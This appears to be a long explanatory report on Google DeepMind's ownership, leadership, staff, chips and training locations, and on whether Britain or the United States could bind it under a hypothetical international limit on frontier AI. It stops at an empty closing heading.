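# Google DeepMind Between Britain and the United States: Which Government Could Bind It Under an International Limit on Frontier AI

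## A London laboratory, an American owner and the question a treaty would raise

Google DeepMind is Google's artificial-intelligence unit. It builds Gemini, the family of models behind Google's chatbot and the AI answers in its search engine. Demis Hassabis and two co-founders started DeepMind in London in 2010. Google bought the start-up in January 2014 for a sum that press reports put at $400 million to $500 million (AFP, *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind*, 2014). In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, an AI team that began inside the American company, to form a single unit under the present name (Hassabis, *Announcing Google DeepMind*, 2023). Its current models belong to the Gemini 4 series. *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented Google's strongest model in late October, and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented a cheaper one three weeks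 later.

"Google DeepMind" is the name of an organisation, not of a single legal company, and a government has to address its orders to a person or a legal entity. At least three companies could receive them. DeepMind Technologies Limited is the English company that Google bought. Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* lists a London address and an incorporation date of 23 September 2010. Google LLC is the American operating company, and Alphabet is the listed American parent of both. The unit's people also work on both sides of the Atlantic. According to Pichai and Hassabis (2026), in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis, who became the unit's chair in August 2026, advises from new offices in London. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* that Kavukcuoglu, who now runs the unit, had moved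 to California within the previous year, and that oversight of Gemini moved with him.

This causes little trouble while the British and American governments want roughly the same thing from the laboratory. It would cause much more if states agreed to limit the most advanced AI, and Britain promised to give it up while the United States did not. Would Google DeepMind then have to stop? The case is hypothetical, since no British government has made such a promise as far as the public record shows, but the companies and laws that would decide it already exist.

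### What an agreement would limit

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the work of building them, but exact definitions vary. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists definitions based on how a model compares with the best existing ones, on whether it could endanger the public, and on legal thresholds for the computation used to train it. It also records the view that the term is hype. The choice of definition makes little practical difference for Google DeepMind, because Google markets Gemini 4 Carbon as a frontier model and an agreement that didn't cover Gemini would have little value.

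A training run is the long computation that produces a model from data. For a leading model, the first stage, which uses the most computation, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. These chips and the processing they do are usually called compute. Developers need compute both to train a model and to run it.

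A training run produces a set of model weights, the numbers that fix how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. Anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model. The weights are a computer file, so their owner can copy them to another country. An engineer in one country can also start and watch a training run in another. A later stage, which refines the raw model for particular uses, takes less compute but much more human labour, and a company may do that work in a third country. So it is not obvious in which country a company "develops" a model, and a treaty that uses the word will need to define it.

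A restraint agreement is an agreement between states to stop, cap or forgo some development of frontier AI. None is in force, but researchers have written designs for one. In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that thinks superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, published a full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would forbid any training run above a set amount of computation, less than a tenth of what OpenAI used to train GPT-4. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, also assumes a ceiling on training compute, but cautions that models would keep improving below it because developers would find better data and algorithms. Such an agreement would therefore slow frontier development but might not stop it.

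Apart from how high to set the ceiling, proposals differ on whether it would be the same for every state. MIRI's draft sets one ceiling for all members and distinguishes the United States and China only by having them run the governing council. Finke likewise imagines the NATO states and China under a single limit. Other designs would let some states keep frontier AI while the rest give it up. The familiar model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, under which five states keep nuclear weapons while all other parties promise never to acquire them and accept international inspection. Britain is one of those five, but in the case examined here it would be among the states that give up frontier AI.

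A negotiator might accept such an unequal bargain for AI for two reasons. The leading state has the most to lose by stopping and may refuse to sign anything that makes it stop; Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months. Inspectors would also find a few permitted developers easier to watch than many. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partly similar arrangement, in which participating countries would withhold large quantities of the most advanced chips from any state that an international agency has not found compliant with its safeguards. A state could gain access to those chips by accepting the safeguards, whereas the nuclear treaty limits nuclear-weapon status to five states by a cutoff date.

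In the unequal design, a pledge to forgo is a state's promise that neither it nor anyone within its legal reach will develop frontier AI. An American exemption is a provision in a restraint agreement that lets the United States continue work the other parties give up. Neither MIRI's draft nor Finke's scenario contains such an exemption, so it is as hypothetical as the British pledge.

### How a state claims authority over a company

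The phrase "within its legal reach" is the awkward part of a pledge to forgo. The equivalent in MIRI's draft is "within its jurisdiction". MIRI's *Summary* says each member agrees neither to carry out forbidden training nor to permit it within its jurisdiction, but does not define "jurisdiction".

Jurisdiction is a state's lawful authority over people, places and acts. States claim it on several grounds, and more than one can apply to the same company.

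Territory is the least controversial basis for jurisdiction. A state may regulate what anyone does on its soil, so an American company that builds an office in London needs British planning permission.

Incorporation is nearly as secure a basis for jurisdiction. A company normally has the nationality of the state where it is incorporated, whoever owns its shares. The International Court of Justice relied on this rule in the Barcelona Traction case of 1970, when it refused to hear Belgium's claim on behalf of Belgian shareholders in a Canadian company. The case concerned which state may bring a claim for a company, not which state may regulate it, but lawyers use much the same test for both. By that test DeepMind Technologies Limited is British, though an American group owns all its shares.

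Britain can apply its criminal law to individual citizens abroad. A British citizen who pays a bribe in another country can face trial at home under the Bribery Act 2010, and Parliament could in principle treat work on a forbidden AI model the same way.

Control by a parent company is the ground for jurisdiction that other governments dispute. A state relying on it regulates a foreign company because the state's own companies or citizens own that company. The American embargo on Cuba, for example, binds foreign subsidiaries of American firms, despite long-standing objections from Britain and the European Union.

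For Google DeepMind, these grounds overlap almost completely. Britain can point to the London offices, the English company and the British staff. The United States can point to Google LLC, Alphabet, any work the unit does in California and any American citizens who work for it in London. It can also assert control over the English company through the parent. Britain cannot make the same argument about the parent, because a subsidiary does not control its owner. International law has no general rule that ranks one ground above another, so both governments may have a respectable claim to regulate the same researcher at the same time.

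To regulate a company, a government needs both the right to make rules, which lawyers call jurisdiction to prescribe, and the right to carry them out by force or penalty, which they call jurisdiction to enforce. A government's rules can apply far abroad, but its right to enforce them generally stops at the border. In the Lotus case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the well-known example of Parliament making it an offence to smoke in the streets of Paris. Smoking there would then be an offence under English law, but a British constable could not arrest a smoker in Paris.

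The same goes for chips. Parliament could forbid Google LLC to train a frontier model in Iowa, but no British inspector could enter the data centre and switch it off without American consent. Britain could act against what Google keeps in Britain, such as its offices, bank accounts and sales, and hope that the threat stops the training in Iowa. American officials likewise have no right to raid an office in London. But the American government has an easier route, because it can penalise Alphabet at home, and Alphabet, as the London company's owner, can give it instructions.

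### The four cases

Britain may forgo frontier AI or not, and so may the United States. That gives four combinations, with different results for Google DeepMind.

| | The United States forgoes | The United States does not forgo |
|---|---|---|
| **Britain forgoes** | Both governments forbid the work. The laboratory stops on both sides of the Atlantic. | Britain forbids work that the United States allows. How much of the laboratory has to stop is open to dispute. |
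| **Britain does not forgo** | American law binds Alphabet, which controls the London company. The laboratory stops in practice. | No treaty limit applies, only the ordinary law of each country. This is the position in December 2026. |

The evidence for placing both countries in the last box is fairly strong. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described a White House meeting in September at which the terms for AI companies were to press ahead and police themselves. That month, more than 70 British MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reported that the government said a ban was not the right approach. When a peer asked about international rules, the Foreign Office replied that existing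 British regulators would oversee most AI at the point of use and that Britain would keep sharing knowledge of the risks with its partners, but it did not mention giving up frontier AI (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

British policy has moved since then, though not as far as a pledge. On 30 November Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants a deal among the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports his warning alongside one from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, which sees no reliable proof that present safety methods will work on more powerful systems. Britain will hold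 the G20 presidency, but Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that it needs the United States and China on board. A rule that humans must stay in control also falls short of a ban on building AI systems, so a company could accept it and carry on training.

Three of the four boxes raise no serious doubt about which government binds the laboratory. If neither country forgoes frontier AI, no treaty limit applies. If both do, every company in the group is under a ban and every office is in a country with a ban, though inspectors may struggle to catch cheating.

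If the United States forgoes frontier AI and Britain does not, their rules would mostly not conflict. Britain would allow frontier AI, not require it, so Alphabet could obey both governments by stopping everywhere. Alphabet might sell the English company to a British buyer, or the London staff might leave and start again. Either way, the result would be a British laboratory that lacked Google's chips and was no longer Google DeepMind.

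If Britain bans the work and the United States exempts it, Alphabet could again satisfy both governments by stopping everywhere, but this time nothing obliges it to. The British ban covers the subsidiary and work in Britain, and leaves the parent free to work elsewhere. If Britain's pledge applies only to its own territory, the London work ends and Gemini continues in California. If it also applies to the English company and British citizens abroad, the rule is wider but would be hard for Britain to enforce. The American exemption could also be read in two ways. It might protect work on American soil, or work by American companies anywhere. On the second reading, a researcher in London could be covered by both the American exemption and the British ban.

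## How Google acquired DeepMind and who now decides its strategy

Alphabet owns the English company outright, and an owner can normally decide what its company does. Knowing this, DeepMind's founders attached conditions to the sale, and later spent about six years seeking a legal structure that would put their work beyond Google's sole control. If they had succeeded, the British government might now be dealing with a self-governing laboratory in London. They failed, and how they failed largely explains who decides DeepMind's strategy today.

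### The sale and its conditions

When Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, the company was three years old and had no product on sale. It had just published research on a program that taught itself to play Atari video games. Facebook had also held talks about buying it. Elon Musk, already an investor, tried to raise money for a rival purchase, according to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of him. Google did not announce the price. Later books, including Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024), a history of the rivalry between DeepMind and OpenAI, put it at about $650 million, in line with the highest press estimates of the time, about £400 million.

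The founders asked for conditions on the sale as well as money. *Book Review*, which covers Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), mentions two of them, that DeepMind would keep some independence from Google and that its headquarters would stay in London. Google also agreed that it would set up an ethics board and that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes. Hassabis spoke publicly about the military condition in the years after the sale.

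The ethics board was potentially the most important of these promises. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843, described a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, under which the board, rather than Google, would control any artificial general intelligence (AGI) that DeepMind built. AGI is a hypothetical program that could do roughly any intellectual work a person can. 9to5Google, summarising the article, described the arrangement as a way to stop Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property.

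The agreement may have given little protection. Google never named the board's members. According to Olson, the board met once, in 2015, at the headquarters of Musk's rocket company SpaceX, and Google then let it lapse. As publicly described, the contract also had a structural weakness because it was between a subsidiary and a member of the group that owned it. Under English company law, a sole shareholder can remove the directors by a simple vote, so if Google had broken the agreement, Google's side could have dismissed the people with authority to sue. Such an agreement is stronger if an outsider can enforce it, but no published text gives any outsider that right.

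No British authority reviewed the sale, and it is hard to see how one could have under the law of the time. The Enterprise Act 2002 let the Office of Fair Trading, then the first-stage competition authority, examine a takeover only if the target's British turnover was above £70 million or the merger gave the combined business at least a quarter of the supply of some good or service in the United Kingdom. DeepMind had next to no turnover and sold nothing that Google sold. Buyers had no duty to notify the authorities of a deal. Ministers could intervene on national security grounds, but generally only if the deal met one of those two tests, apart from special cases such as defence contractors.

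DeepMind was not unusual in this respect. *Unlocking Digital Competition* (2019), a review that the economist Jason Furman led for the Treasury, counted more than 400 acquisitions by the five largest technology companies over ten years and found that no authority anywhere had blocked one. Ministers gained a wider power to examine takeovers on security grounds only in January 2022, eight years after Google bought DeepMind. So Britain attached no conditions of its own in 2014, and every limit on what Google could do with DeepMind came from a private contract, which the parties can change without government approval.

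### The attempt to win legal independence

In 2015 Google moved its more speculative ventures into separate companies under a new parent, Alphabet, which gave DeepMind's founders an opening to seek more independence. Olson first reported their plans in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021 and gave a fuller account in *Supremacy*. The plans grew more ambitious over time. The mildest would have made DeepMind a separate company within Alphabet, with its own board, like the self-driving-car business. Under the most ambitious, it would have become what the founders called a "global interest company", with duties to the wider world as well as to its funders. They announced the plan to their staff at a retreat in Scotland in 2017.

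Singh (2021) summarised the Journal's report in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* and listed a partial spin-out and a legal form used by non-profit groups among the options DeepMind's leaders proposed. The founders reasoned that no single corporation should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build.

In a partial spin-out, Alphabet would have sold or given away some of its DeepMind shares and kept the rest. Whether it still controlled DeepMind would then have depended on how many votes it kept and who appointed the board. A non-profit form could have reduced Alphabet's control further. British law provides, for example, for a company limited by guarantee, which has members instead of shareholders and therefore no shares to buy. Google could still have had great influence over such a company as its main funder and supplier of computers, but that influence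 would have come from contracts, without an owner's power to replace the board.

Google let the talks run for years. According to Olson, its executives at times encouraged the founders to believe that an agreement was close. The two sides never completed one, and in late April 2021 Hassabis told staff that the talks were over. Singh also reported that, in place of an agreement, an ethics board staffed mostly with Google executives would review DeepMind's work. In 2014, an ethics board had been meant to keep DeepMind's most dangerous technology out of Google's sole control.

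Money was probably Alphabet's main reason for refusing DeepMind independence. DeepMind lost about £477 million in 2019, and that year another company in the group wrote off about £1.1 billion in loans to it. In The Verge Today's crude summary, Google paid for DeepMind's large losses and badly wanted to make some money from its researchers. An independent DeepMind would have needed either the same subsidy from a company that no longer owned it or another backer of similar size. Hassabis did look for income elsewhere. According to TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), he secretly built a hedge fund inside DeepMind, hoping to outdo Jim Simons, the mathematician who founded one of the most profitable funds in history. Whatever its purpose, the fund did not give DeepMind enough income to support itself.

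### The merger of 2023 and the change of August 2026

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google was behind, although it had done much of the underlying research. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain. Hassabis became chief executive of the combined unit and reported to Sundar Pichai, who runs both Google and Alphabet. Jeff Dean, a senior figure from the American side, became chief scientist. In *Google DeepMind*, Pichai and Hassabis told employees that the unit would build more capable systems more safely and responsibly.

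The 2023 merger affected control of DeepMind more than the failed talks had. DeepMind had been mainly a research laboratory whose results Google sometimes used. After the merger, it built the model on which Google's search engine, office software and chatbot depend. Hassabis gained a far larger organisation and a claim on far more computing power. But a company cannot easily grant independence to the unit that makes its central product, and there is no sign that the founders asked for it again.

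The second change came on 5 August 2026, when Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. He continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, the group's drug-discovery company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then Google DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over its daily operations as a senior vice president. According to memos that Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff, Kavukcuoglu oversees Gemini model development, frontier research and the teams behind the Gemini app. He reports to Pichai. Hassabis wrote that he had handed over his day-to-day responsibilities to concentrate on the larger questions that AGI raises.

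One line in his memo suggests that the handover had begun earlier. He wrote that the Gemini models were in good hands with Kavukcuoglu and his colleagues, "as they have been for a while".

Pichai had already given Kavukcuoglu the additional title of chief AI architect for Google in June 2025. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) quoted from a memo in which Pichai told senior managers that Kavukcuoglu would move from London to California. At first Kavukcuoglu reported to Pichai in the new post and to Hassabis in the old one. The August change ended his reporting to Hassabis, so the head of Gemini no longer reports to anyone based in London.

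Whether this was a planned succession or a demotion is disputed. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported it alongside a run of bad news: Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, and the unit had lost Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Dean left on the day of the reshuffle to start his own company. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 August that some employees wondered whether Hassabis would eventually leave altogether. Three days later, Fortune (2026) cited several engineers who thought power had been moving from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View for some time, and who feared that what remained of the barrier between DeepMind and its parent would disappear. A Google spokesperson rejected this, saying that London remained central and the unit kept its research autonomy.

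The engineers and the spokesperson may both be right, since they are talking about different things. A research group can choose its own problems while someone else decides which models to train, when to release them and who to sell them to. A restraint agreement would cover those decisions about models, and the reporting line for them is fairly clear.

### The companies behind the name

Pichai can easily redraw internal reporting lines, but the legal entities are harder to change. The most informative public record of those entities is the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for 2024, which the English company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, signed in July 2025.

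The English company has a single share, with a face value of a hundredth of a penny and one vote, which belongs to DeepMind Holdings Limited, another British company. Google LLC, which the accounts call an intermediate parent, is further up the chain, and Alphabet is at the top. Companies House's *Filing history for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED* records that the holding company replaced Alphabet as the registered controller in November 2019. The founders were still negotiating for independence at the time, but Alphabet kept control because it ultimately owned the new holding company.

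| Company | Where incorporated | Part it plays |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Technologies Limited | England | Does research and development for other companies in the group |
| DeepMind Holdings Limited | United Kingdom | Owns the single share in DeepMind Technologies Limited |
| Google LLC | United States | Intermediate parent; promises the English company financial support; owns the American trademark "DeepMind" |
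| GDM Holding LLC | United States | Appears as owner or co-owner on recent patent applications |
| Alphabet Inc. | United States | Ultimate parent of the group |

Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan were the only directors of DeepMind Technologies Limited in 2024 and up to the signing of the accounts. Neither Hassabis nor Kavukcuoglu was on the board. CorpSignals' *Deepmind Technologies Limited* lists one director as resident in Ireland and the other in the United States. Bohan was still signing for the company in July 2026, when he approved its return on how promptly it pays suppliers (*Published reports*, 2026). Directors of an English company owe it legal duties wherever they live, but a British minister who summoned this board would get two people whose names few of the laboratory's researchers would recognise.

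DeepMind states in its accounts that management makes the operational decisions and reports to Alphabet's board on business relationships, research collaborations and compliance, and that the English company's directors receive the same information. This arrangement is common in a wholly owned subsidiary, but it means that the English company's formal board does not settle strategy.

The company also depends on the rest of Alphabet financially. Its revenue in 2024 was £1,325 million, down from £1,527 million the year before, and consisted of payments from other companies in the group for research and development. It charges them its costs plus a margin, which left it a profit of £174 million after tax. Google LLC has promised in writing to support it financially for at least a year at a time, and the directors rely on that promise when they certify that the company can pay its debts. The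 staff are on the payrolls of other Alphabet companies, which charged the English company £1,012 million for staff and related costs. The English company's own equipment and furniture had a book value of £176,000.

DeepMind Technologies Limited is in effect a contractor whose only client is its owner, Alphabet. If Alphabet wanted the research done elsewhere, its other subsidiaries could stop placing orders with the company. Alphabet would not need to close it or override its board.

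It is less clear who owns the researchers' inventions. This matters because an owner of intellectual property can license it, move it or refuse to hand it over. The only intangible asset on the company's balance sheet is £1.2 million of goodwill from a past purchase, but its inventions would not appear there even if it owned them all, because it records research as a cost in the year it happens. The description of its business suggests that its clients may own the inventions, since clients usually own the results of contract research. Under the company's accounting policy, control of the service also passes to its clients as it does the work. The accounts do not settle the question, and the contracts are private.

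Patent ownership is split between Britain and the United States, with some movement towards the United States. Trea, a patent database, lists patents granted to DeepMind Technologies Limited in 2021 and 2022, and an application published in June 2025 under GDM Holding LLC. IPqwery's page *DeepMind Technologies Limited* includes an application from the same month, on a method for training models by reward, that names both companies as owners. Google LLC owns the American trademark "DeepMind", according to Gleanmark's *DEEPMIND Trademark*.

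Patents and trademarks are also the less valuable part of the intellectual property. AI companies generally protect their model weights and training methods by keeping them secret, and no public register records who owns them. It would be surprising if Alphabet had left the ownership of Gemini with a small English contractor, but no public document rules it out.

### A test case: the Pentagon agreement

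A dispute in 2026 is better evidence of who decides DeepMind's strategy than charts and accounts, which show only who could decide it. It concerned a subject the founders had tried to put off limits in 2014.

In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that commitment in February 2025. Hassabis and one other executive signed the announcement.

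In April 2026 Google agreed to let the American military use AI models built by Google DeepMind for classified work, despite an employee petition asking it to refuse. On 1 May the Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department, named Google among eight companies with agreements for AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Workers in UK Launch Union Bid Over Military AI Deals* reported that the agreement covers any lawful purpose, which staff feared might include autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Outsiders cannot judge whether the agreement breaks the 2014 condition, because nobody has published the terms of the sale or any later changes to them.

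Some of the London staff sought union recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the unions on behalf of a whole group of workers. Members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at the laboratory voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition, and on 5 May the CWU and a second union, Unite, wrote to Google to ask for it. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that there had been no vote to unionise at that stage, meaning no vote among employees in general, so the 98% reflects the views of union members only. Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that on 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body.

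The talks did not produce an agreement, and on 12 November the unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such cases, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), summarising a report in WIRED, said roughly 1,000 staff would be covered. A CWU officer complained that management had left the matter to its personnel department as a box-ticking exercise. Google DeepMind replied that it had listened to employees on both sides and acted in good faith. Steinhorn's *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) reported that the ballot had not yet been held at the beginning of December.

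By August, several employees had resigned and publicly given the Pentagon agreement as their reason (Axios, *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). The best-known resignation came in October, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left in protest at the current military contracts (Biddle, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, 2026). According to Steinhorn, she thought the contracts lacked proper human oversight of automated decisions to kill. She also made public an employment contract that barred researchers for life from disparaging DeepMind, and the company is now considering amending those clauses for existing staff.

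That amendment is the campaign's clearest win so far, but the Pentagon agreement stands. Winning the ballot would not necessarily change this. When a union wins recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee, British law by default requires the employer to negotiate only over pay, hours and holidays. The organisers want a right to refuse work on ethical grounds, but Steinhorn reports that the company's lawyers say such questions fall outside the bargaining. The lawyers have a good case on the wording of the statute. The staff would have to rely on being hard to replace, and the two current employees who spoke to Steinhorn believe that they are.

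The affair shows that London's employees could not stop a decision Google had taken for the whole company. It shows much less about London's managers. There is no public evidence that Hassabis opposed the agreement, and his signature on the 2025 announcement suggests that he had already accepted a change of policy, so the affair can't be treated as a simple contest between London and California. If the laboratory's leaders had wanted to enforce the old ban and Google had overruled them, that would have been a far harder test, and it would probably have left more evidence.

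### How far London has shaped the strategy

The influence has arguably run the other way, from DeepMind to Google. In 2023 Google put DeepMind's founder, rather than its own Californian team, in charge of the combined unit. Over the next year and a half it moved more of its own people under him, including model-building teams from Google Research and the team behind the Gemini app.

Hassabis also changed how the researchers worked. According to TBPN Digest's summary of Mallaby's account, Hassabis had learned to use "strike teams" when he made video games, and he brought the method to the merged unit, taking researchers off their separate projects to work on shared code towards a defined result. Within two and a half years Gemini had overtaken OpenAI's models on benchmarks. Mallaby had long access to Hassabis, so his account may favour him. Google's chips and money must also have contributed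 a good deal to the recovery, though Hassabis chose the method.

Kavukcuoglu has spent 13 years at DeepMind, where he started the deep-learning group and worked on the Atari-playing program that first attracted buyers for the company. The London laboratory shaped how he thinks, and he took charge of Google's most important models when he moved to California, near Mountain View. The move alone is little reason to expect him to think differently or change the unit's priorities.

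Hassabis, too, still has influence. As Alphabet's chief scientist, he works with Pichai on what his memo calls strategic and global AGI matters, and it would be odd if Pichai ignored him. But Google DeepMind has no board in the legal sense, so as its chair he can advise and persuade but has no vote that could block a training run or a contract. His lack of formal power makes no visible difference while Pichai agrees with him. It could matter under a British ban on frontier AI, because the authority to move Gemini's development out of London, or to stop it, belongs to Kavukcuoglu and Pichai.

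## Where the staff, the chips and the model weights are

Kavukcuoglu and Pichai could order Gemini's development out of London, but how much they would have to move depends on what is there now. To build a Gemini model, Google needs researchers and engineers, chips, data centres to house them, and a great deal of data. It then copies the finished weights to the data centres that run the model for users. London has perhaps a quarter of the people. Most of the rest is probably in the United States, although Google discloses little about where it trains its models.

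### How many people work in London

The English company's accounts contain no headcount for the London laboratory, because on paper the company employs nobody. The laboratory's staff work for other Alphabet companies, which the accounts do not name.

The best figure for the whole unit comes from The Information, an American technology news site, which counted about 5,600 employees in September 2025, up from 2,500 two years earlier. Part of that growth came from Google teams that the unit absorbed after the merger.

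The split between countries is harder to establish. Revelio Labs' *How many employees work at DeepMind?* (2026) estimates from public professional data that DeepMind had 4,013 employees as of March 2026, with 56% in North America, 26% in Northern Europe, 8% in Western Europe and 6% in South Asia. It gives no separate figure for Britain, but statistical definitions of Northern Europe usually include Britain, and most of the 1,026 people counted there presumably work in London. The union's figure is close to this, as CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* refers to more than 1,000 workers at the London offices.

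Both numbers may be low. Revelio's total is about 1,600 below The Information's, though it is six months more recent, so its method probably misses people. If it misses them evenly across regions, Northern Europe would have around 1,450 employees. The English company's accounts are also evidence of a higher number, because its staff and related costs for 2024 would average about £1 million a person if it had 1,000 people, which is high even for this industry. A fair guess is that London has between 1,000 and 1,500 of the unit's staff, or roughly a fifth to a quarter, and North America has somewhat more than half.

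None of these sources gives the number of researchers or engineers in London. Revelio sorts the whole unit by department, but it puts 22% of the staff in sales and marketing. That is hard to believe of an AI laboratory, so Revelio's finer categories deserve little weight.

### Which Gemini work London does

Some of the London staff work on Gemini. The London office has a Gemini area, where Hassabis was rarely seen, a former employee told Fortune (2026). Fortune also reported that when staff campaigned against Google's military contracts in May, they planned research strikes that would include stopping work on core products such as the Gemini assistant. This threat would have had little force if nobody in London worked on those products. But Google has not published a breakdown of Gemini's teams by city, so outsiders cannot tell whether London handles, for example, a whole stage of training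 or parts of every stage.

More is known about where the leaders work. *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that after the 2023 merger, researchers from the two old laboratories kept working on separate continents, which slowed decisions and frustrated people on both sides. To fix this, Google gathered many of Gemini's leaders in Mountain View in 2026. Kavukcuoglu and Sebastian Borgeaud, who heads an important project on AI coding, both moved there from Britain. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin is also deeply involved with Gemini and describes his role as poking and prodding Kavukcuoglu's team.

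Hassabis is staying in London, and a Google spokesperson told Nolan (*Behind the exit of DeepMind's CEO*, 2026) that much of the unit's leadership would stay there too. This is compatible with the move to California, because Google DeepMind does much besides Gemini, including scientific research. On the available evidence, staff in California lead Gemini as a whole and staff in London contribute to it.

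London's contribution could shrink. David Silver, one of its best-known researchers, left earlier in 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence, a start-up that raised $1.1 billion. Jonas Adler, Alexander Pritzel and John Jumper, who worked on the protein-structure program AlphaFold, went to Anthropic.

However, Google's property decisions suggest that it expects to stay in London. In the summer of 2026 DeepMind moved into Platform 37, a new Google building at King's Cross with room for about 7,000 people. In November Google secured its former UK headquarters nearby, according to *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents* (Shepherd, 2026). These buildings serve all of Google's London business, so they are weak evidence about Gemini in particular.

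Researchers can leave faster than any company can move its equipment. When Jeff Dean left Google in August, three other prominent engineers and researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le, joined him in founding a company called Discovery Loop. But they still needed compute, and Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet would supply it and invest in the company. Researchers who left the London office together would also need compute, and might not find such a willing supplier.

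### The chips and where Google trains

Google trains its models mainly on its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), while most AI companies use chips from Nvidia. Google has run TPUs in its data centres since 2015. They specialise in large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a neural network's computation, and perform these very efficiently. According to The Next Web's *Demis Hassabis says Google DeepMind had to return to its startup roots*, custom chip partnerships support part of the company's expansion. Broadcom, an American company, has long helped design TPUs, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, so neither Britain nor the United States has the whole supply chain within its borders.

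Google wires TPUs together into groups called pods. According to its first Gemini technical report, *Gemini* (2023), Google trained the largest model, Gemini Ultra, on several pods of 4,096 chips in more than one data centre. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the same arrangement with newer chips in pods of 8,960.

In rough outline, each pod holds a complete copy of the model, divided among its chips. Every pod processes a different batch of data and calculates how the weights should change to reduce the model's errors on that batch. The pods then exchange these corrections over Google's network and average them. Each pod applies the average to its own copy, so all the copies are identical again before the next step begins. A single control program can direct the entire process. Training a large model repeats this cycle a great many times, so the links between data centres have to be fast and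 reliable.

An inspector would learn a good deal from these reports about how Google trains a model, but neither report names the data centres or the countries they are in. The 2.5 report also leaves out how many pods Google used. The model card for Gemini 3 Pro, a shorter document that Google published with that model in November 2025, is even less informative, naming TPUs as the hardware but giving no location.

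Most of the training probably happens in the United States. At the end of 2023, roughly three-quarters of the property and equipment of Alphabet, Google's parent company, was there, measured by book value and including leased property. The need for fast links also favours data centres that are close together. In 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis identified two clusters of Google sites suited to joint training, one in Iowa and Nebraska and the other in Ohio. But this evidence is indirect. Google also has large data centres in the Netherlands, Finland, Belgium and Ireland, and the technical reports do not rule out training there.

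Training may also become less tied to one place. In 2023 researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which each group of chips trains on its own for several hundred steps before exchanging corrections with the others. In experiments on models that were small by frontier standards, this cut communication about 500-fold with little or no loss of quality. If the method works as well for the largest models, a company could spread a single training run over several countries, and a treaty that banned training in a country would have to specify how much of a run must happen there to count.

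### How much compute Google has

Alphabet spent $91.4 billion on capital projects in 2025, most of it on servers and data centres. Early in 2026 it forecast $175 billion to $185 billion for the year, and by August it had raised the upper figure to $205 billion, according to The Straits Times.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that Google had computing power equivalent to more than a million H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. Most of it came from TPUs. Google does not publish a full count of its chips, so Epoch worked from indirect evidence. The estimate predates the spending of 2025 and 2026, so the present total must be much larger.

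That total also includes chips that Google DeepMind cannot use. Google uses its chips to answer search queries, run YouTube and serve outside customers. One customer, Anthropic, agreed in October 2025 to take up to a million TPUs. A government that wanted to limit Gemini by limiting chips would need to know what share goes to training, and Epoch's estimate does not separate that share from other uses.

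### What Google has in Britain

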